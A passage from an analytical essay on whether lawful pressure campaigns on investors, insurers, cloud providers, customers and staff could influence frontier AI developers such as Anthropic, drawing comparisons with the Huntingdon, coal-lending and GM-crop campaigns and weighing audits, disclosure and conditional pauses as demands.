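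Separating the effects of lawful pressure from those of crime is even harder, because SHAC's open protesters and its underground worked from the same published targets. By its own count, SHAC UK was sending details of these targets to a mailing list of 10,000 people in 2009. The ideal comparison would be between similar firms that faced only one kind of pressure, but there were few such firms in the campaign.

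The coal policies are the best substitute, since banks adopted them with no comparable campaign of arson and threats against their staff. They suggest that pressure can change lending without intimidation, though activists weren't the only source of that pressure, because investors and some regulators wanted the policies too. Larger banks were the most likely to adopt the policies, regardless of their coal business. Larger banks and those under media pressure were also more likely to cut their loans over mountaintop mining. Both findings fit the idea that a visible firm has more to lose.

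## Where AI developers depend on others, and whether pressure there could work

A frontier AI developer depends on investors, insurers, chip makers, cloud companies, customers and a fairly small number of skilled people. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 shows how much the company depends on some of them. It took in $16.28 billion in the first half of the year, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. It spent about $12 billion on computing and infrastructure, four-fifths of it to develop future models.

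### Investors and lenders

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed. That would pay for more than five years of computing at the rate it spent in the first half of 2026, even with no revenue. So investors can't stop the company from operating by refusing to buy shares. Investors had far more power a few years ago, when the company had little revenue.

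They could still limit its growth. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, and to as much as $750 billion if leased chips are included. Spread evenly over ten years, the larger sum would come to $75 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year, so it would have to cover the difference with revenue growth or investors' money.

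But many investors want to fund AI developers. Your AI Reference (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and Anthropic $65 billion about two months later. Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that more than 80 per cent of the market would have to take part in a divestment for it to have a significant effect, and nothing suggests that so many investors are about to refuse.

Lenders could matter more if a developer ran short of money. Anthropic warns that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere, bring forward debt repayments and threaten its access to computing, according to Madison Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Anthropic can't cut back as easily as Adani, which could build a smaller mine when banks refused to lend, because it owes much of the money for its computing power whether or not it uses it. A lender's refusal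 would therefore do most harm after a sharp fall in revenue, much as Huntingdon was most exposed when its loan fell due in a bad year. With $131 billion in hand, Anthropic is far from that position.

### Insurers

Insurers have begun to limit their cover for AI without any campaign pressing them to. ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has written three exclusions for generative AI, which Jergler (2026) describes in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. In July, insurers were filing to use the exclusions, and nobody knew how widely they would apply them. By September, one of the exclusions was on thousands of policies, according to Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on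 thousands of CGL policies*.

Developers also have trouble getting insurance. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, though one person put the figure much lower. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

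The exit condition is easy to meet for insurers. Suppose an insurer charges $15 million a year for $300 million of cover. If it thinks the chance of paying out in full is above 5 per cent a year, it should refuse, whether or not anyone protests.

The replacement condition is harder to meet, because a rich developer can carry the risk itself. The $300 million is less than a quarter of 1 per cent of what Anthropic had on hand. According to Insurance Journal, OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money, possibly in its own insurance company. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*), but the company carried on. California requires employers to insure against injuries to their staff, but a state fund covers employers that private insurers turn away, much as the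 British government covered Huntingdon.

Insurers probably have more influence when they set terms than when they withdraw. For example, an insurer could make an outside safety audit a condition of cover. The exclusions also give business customers a reason to ask the developer to bear the risk. Sellers reports that Anthropic has promised to compensate some parties without a cap. Such promises give a developer a financial reason to prevent harm.

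Some in the insurance business oppose broad AI exclusions. John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, warned that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh dropped Huntingdon under pressure, but Huntingdon was one client, and AI affects nearly all of Marsh's clients.

### Chip makers and cloud providers

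Anthropic runs its models on three families of chips, designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Losing one would hurt the company, but it could shift work to the other two. All three designers rely heavily on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer with no close replacement. If TSMC refused to make chips for AI, the replacement condition would hold for the whole industry. But chips for AI and other demanding computing bring in more than half of TSMC's revenue, so no lawful campaign could make that business unprofitable.

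The cloud contracts are also very large. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended filing put its minimum payments at $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. If Amazon kept a fifth of its contract as profit, it would earn $22 billion. Amazon could not afford to leave, whereas Huntingdon's brokers, auditors and market makers could, because each earned only a small part of Huntingdon's revenue of about $100 million a year.

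Many of these suppliers also own part of the developer. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists commitments to invest up to $5 billion from Microsoft and up to $10 billion from Nvidia, and $5 billion from Amazon with up to $20 billion more to follow. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. For a supplier like this, the exit condition becomes

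*expected cost of staying > profit from the account + s × L,*

where *s* is the supplier's share of the developer and *L* is the fall in the developer's value if the supplier leaves. Suppose a cloud company owns 10 per cent of a developer worth $1.27 trillion, and its departure would lower that value by 5 per cent. Leaving would cost it $6.35 billion on its shares alone.

A supplier that owns a stake in a developer can eventually leave. Stephens owned part of Huntingdon and left within about a year, after finding buyers.

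If a large cloud provider did leave, Anthropic might struggle. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who thinks Anthropic has more room for error than smaller developers, because it has spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. But the main American data centre markets have almost no vacant space, so replacing Amazon, Google or Microsoft could take many months. These three could probably harm Anthropic more by leaving than any of its other suppliers could, but they also have the strongest reasons to stay.

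One contract, worth up to $45 billion and apparently with SpaceX, is easier to end because either side can do so with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital. SpaceX also develops AI, so it is more likely to end the deal to hurt a competitor than to please protesters.

A narrower demand has a better chance of success. Microsoft cut off some services to the Israeli defence ministry but kept it as a customer, and a cloud company could similarly enforce its own terms against a particular use of AI. The developer would stay in business, though, and most campaigners who fear advanced AI want more than an end to one use.

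### Business customers and consumers

Customers can leave much more easily than suppliers. According to the prospectus, many contracts let them reduce or stop their use with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had more than 1,000 customers paying over $1 million a year, according to PitchBook (2026). Many are well-known companies that may care what the public thinks. Several developers sell similar products, so a customer's "profit from the account" is only Claude's advantage over the next best model, which may be small.

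A great many customers would have to leave to make a difference, though. At the third-quarter rate, a tenth of Anthropic's revenue is $6.7 billion a year, or 6,700 customers paying $1 million each. The company's revenue had grown 45 per cent in three months, and at that pace it would make up for losing those customers in less than a month.

Anthropic expects its growth to slow. If it does, losing customers would hurt more, because the company's payments to cloud companies are largely fixed. Anthropic is therefore offering discounts to customers who sign for several years and commit to a minimum spend. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver. These contracts hinder campaigners as the bank loans for Dakota Access did, because a customer who has signed has to pay even if it no longer wants the service.

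Consumers brought in only about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so OpenAI is a better target for a consumer boycott. QuitGPT tried one, but OpenAI kept growing. Individuals lose little by cancelling, but a developer with tens of millions of subscribers can replace a few hundred thousand who leave.

### Skilled staff

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him, and he was back within five days. OpenAI could not have replaced nine-tenths of its staff. The employees weren't seeking greater safety, but no boycott or picket has changed an AI developer's decision so quickly.

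Staff have also used this power to try to influence how their company's AI is used. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US Defense Department. In June of that year, Google announced it would not renew the contract. Like the textile union in its campaign at J.P. Stevens, the employees asked for something the company could grant and still stay in business.

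An employee who resigns alone has much less effect, because the developer can hire someone else, quite possibly someone less worried about safety. The employee may also give up a large salary and valuable shares. So employees who share campaigners' concerns may have more influence if they stay and act together. Leaving may also cost some of them less once they can sell their shares freely.

Staff may lose this leverage. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company would lose to rivals if the plan failed. If the plan works, Anthropic will need fewer researchers for the same work, so threats to resign will put less pressure on the company.

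### Governments and the cost of refusing a client

The British government helped Huntingdon only after the company had lost its bank. AI developers are more important to governments than Huntingdon was. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and in August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of almost 10 per cent in the struggling chip maker Intel. A government that will buy part of a chip company could well find a bank or an insurer for a leading AI developer. It might not help every developer equally, as the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic suggests.

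The US government has also made it riskier for banks to drop clients. On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking". The term covers restricting service because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of political objections to the customer's lawful business. The order directed regulators to look for banks that had done this and to penalise them where the law allowed. It also directed them to stop considering reputation risk, the danger that a client will damage a bank's good name.

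In October 2025 two bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed a rule to carry this out. It would stop their supervisors from criticising a bank over reputation risk or pressing it to drop a customer because of the customer's politics or lawful but disfavoured business. In December the OCC announced preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted service to some lawful industries, including coal mining.

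A bank can still turn clients away, for example because it doubts that a borrower will repay. But refusing a developer because activists object to AI now carries a legal risk, which gives banks another reason not to drop one. A campaign's letter could become evidence against a bank that does what the campaign asks. A bank could more safely act on a letter about the developer's fixed payments or missing insurance than on one about the morality of building AI.

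Financiers who act together also risk antitrust challenges. In May 2023, 23 Republican state attorneys general questioned whether an alliance of insurers with climate targets broke antitrust law. Many members left, and the alliance closed the following year. The equivalent alliance of banks shut down in October 2025. Texas and ten other states have sued the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of conspiring to reduce coal production. In August 2025, a federal judge let most of the case proceed.

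Each bank could lawfully decide on its own to limit lending to AI developers, but banks that agreed on common limits would risk a lawsuit. This is a problem for campaigners, because Green and Vallee's coal results suggest that lenders have an effect when many of them stop lending.

### The debate over corporate campaigns for AI safety

Some AI safety advocates argued in 2023 that their movement should copy campaigns for farm animals. Lewis Bollard, whose foundation, Open Philanthropy, paid for many of those campaigns, counted about 3,000 new corporate policies in ten years. Companies that promised to stop using eggs from caged hens had kept 88 per cent of the promises that had come due. These advocates saw a gap between experts who politely advised AI companies and governments and protesters who demanded a halt. They wanted professional groups that would negotiate with a company first and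 embarrass it if it refused.

Tyler Johnston, who had worked on such campaigns before he turned to AI, objected that a company usually gives in only when resisting costs more than yielding. A food company can switch to cage-free eggs within months by paying somewhat more for one ingredient, so it knows roughly the most that yielding can cost. If yielding made an AI developer fall behind its rivals, it might lose almost everything it hopes to gain, so a campaign would have to threaten it with huge losses to win any serious safeguard.

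The reply was that a race also makes the campaign more powerful, because if a few months matter so much, a campaign that can delay a company by that long is a serious threat. Johnston accepted the point and became much less sure of his objection.

Baron and Diermeier's inequality shows why both arguments have force. Suppose each month's delay costs a developer *v*. A safeguard would delay it by *m* months, and the campaign can delay it by *d* months if it refuses. With no reward on offer, the developer gives in when

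*d × v ≥ m × v, or simply d ≥ m.*

However much a month is worth in the race, the campaign has to cause at least as much delay as the safeguard would. For example, an audit that takes two weeks requires a credible threat of at least two weeks' delay.

By this test, protests at AI companies' offices have been far too weak, since nobody has reported that a sit-in delayed a model. Opponents of data centres and employees acting together could plausibly cause longer delays. The calculation also leaves out that a company may give in to protect its reputation, so activists may be able to win cheap safeguards without causing any delay.

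Johnston's second worry, set out in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, was that pressure can teach companies to look safer instead of being safer. One campaign had run advertisements quoting AI leaders admitting that their technology could end in catastrophe. Johnston feared that such leaders would learn to keep quiet, and that companies would stop publishing safety policies if an imperfect policy brought more criticism than having none. He preferred the approach of the group Mercy for Animals, which publicly commended the restaurant chain Popeyes for one improvement. The praise showed Popeyes and its competitors that progress would be rewarded, even if the chain still had a long way to go.

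One reply was that the public ought to know when people build something they believe might kill everyone. Another was that different groups could supply the praise and the criticism, and that AI leaders were unlikely to stop talking and leave the debate to others. The person who made this second argument withdrew it after Johnston distinguished radical pressure over an issue in general, which may help moderates, from attacks on a particular small improvement, such as some activists' claim that cage-free eggs were a scam, which probably make that improvement less likely.

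Anthropic's share sale partly supports Johnston's concern, because protesters quoted the prospectus's warning of catastrophe against the company. However, securities law requires a company selling shares to disclose serious risks, so it can't leave them out. It can choose what to emphasize, and Mowshowitz thought the filing played the danger down considerably. Campaigners therefore have good reason to ask for disclosures that regulators or an outside auditor can check.

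The demand also has to be specific. In 2023 Johnston found that nobody had settled what an audit of an AI model should contain or who should do it, which made it easy for developers to make vague promises. Animal campaigners had solved a similar problem by asking food companies to commit to chicken breeds that an independent certifier would later approve. AI campaigners can now be more precise by asking other developers to match the access that METR has to Anthropic.

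### The comparison with genetically modified crops

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops did better than most. The British supermarket Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other large chains followed within about a year. European countries then approved no new GM crops for several years. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on less than 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

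The supermarkets fitted the exit condition well. They were visible and could buy ordinary soya and maize instead, and shoppers saw little benefit in the new crops. But several governments had begun banning GM crops in 1997, before the supermarkets acted, and a scare over mad cow disease had already made people nervous about food. Pressure on companies probably strengthened a change that was already under way. Some activists also destroyed crops in the fields, which makes the effect of lawful pressure hard to isolate.

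It is harder to get sellers to drop AI, because many people find it useful and companies build it into thousands of products. But Anthropic now needs rapidly growing revenue to pay for its computing, so its customers have more potential influence than they did in 2023. This weakens an argument common at the time, that developers were losing money anyway and would not care about sales.

Public unease could still produce something like the European restrictions on GM crops. Data centres have become an election issue in the United States, and voters can press the officials who decide on their permits. But the European restrictions left American farmers free to plant GM crops, and AI companies can move their work elsewhere more easily than farmers can.

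### When rivals gain

A campaign against one developer may mostly help the others. Companies that stop using Claude will often switch to ChatGPT or Gemini, and some people who left ChatGPT in February went to Claude. If Anthropic gave up a data centre, a competitor would probably take it. In the short run, a customer boycott may not reduce Anthropic's research. Anthropic has to pay for its computing power anyway, so it could use the capacity that departing customers free up to train new models, as long as its money lasts.

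Let *x* be the amount of work that a campaign stops at one developer, and *δ* the share of it that moves to rivals. Let *a* be the danger from each unit of the target's work, and *b* the danger from each unit of its rivals'. The campaign reduces the total danger only if

*a × x > b × δ × x, or a > δ × b.*

If nine-tenths of the target's work moves to rivals and all developers are equally dangerous, the campaign removes only a tenth of the danger it appears to remove. If the target is a fifth less dangerous than its rivals, the campaign removes 0.8 units of danger for every 0.9 it adds elsewhere, which makes things slightly worse. Nobody can measure these quantities well, but campaigners who choose the developer that talks most about safety, because it seems the most likely to listen, should worry about this result.

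The calculation leaves out how one developer's closure might affect the others. They might become more careful after seeing a rival forced out, and investors might demand a higher return from all of them. Activists against Huntingdon hoped for a similar wider effect. But the remaining developers might instead decide to grow quickly and secure government protection before campaigners target them.

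A demand for audits causes much less displacement, because the target keeps its customers and computing power. It is also easier to accept. Once one developer agrees, campaigners can praise it and ask the next for the same, so the first is at a disadvantage only for a while. But an audit may find a danger that nobody acts on. Anthropic says it may delay or withhold a model if tests show the need, but EconoTimes notes that the company also warned this could damage its competitive position.

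A developer gives up even less by agreeing to disclosure. Publishing its safety tests, incidents and government contracts reveals some secrets but sacrifices little of its lead. Investors, insurers and customers can then act on the information for their own reasons, without campaigners having to persuade each of them. But disclosure alone doesn't stop a dangerous project.

With a conditional pause, a developer promises to stop training stronger models if its main rivals do the same. This addresses displacement, because a developer that paused alone for six months would fall six months behind its rivals, while a joint pause would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but won't slow down on its own. A conditional promise is therefore close to what Anthropic already says it wants, and campaigners could concentrate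 on the developers that refuse to make one.

A developer that promises to pause if its important rivals also pause has to do nothing until the last of them joins, so an insincere company can safely make the promise. Someone also has to check that every developer has stopped, including those in China. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, so a joint pause would probably need government approval.
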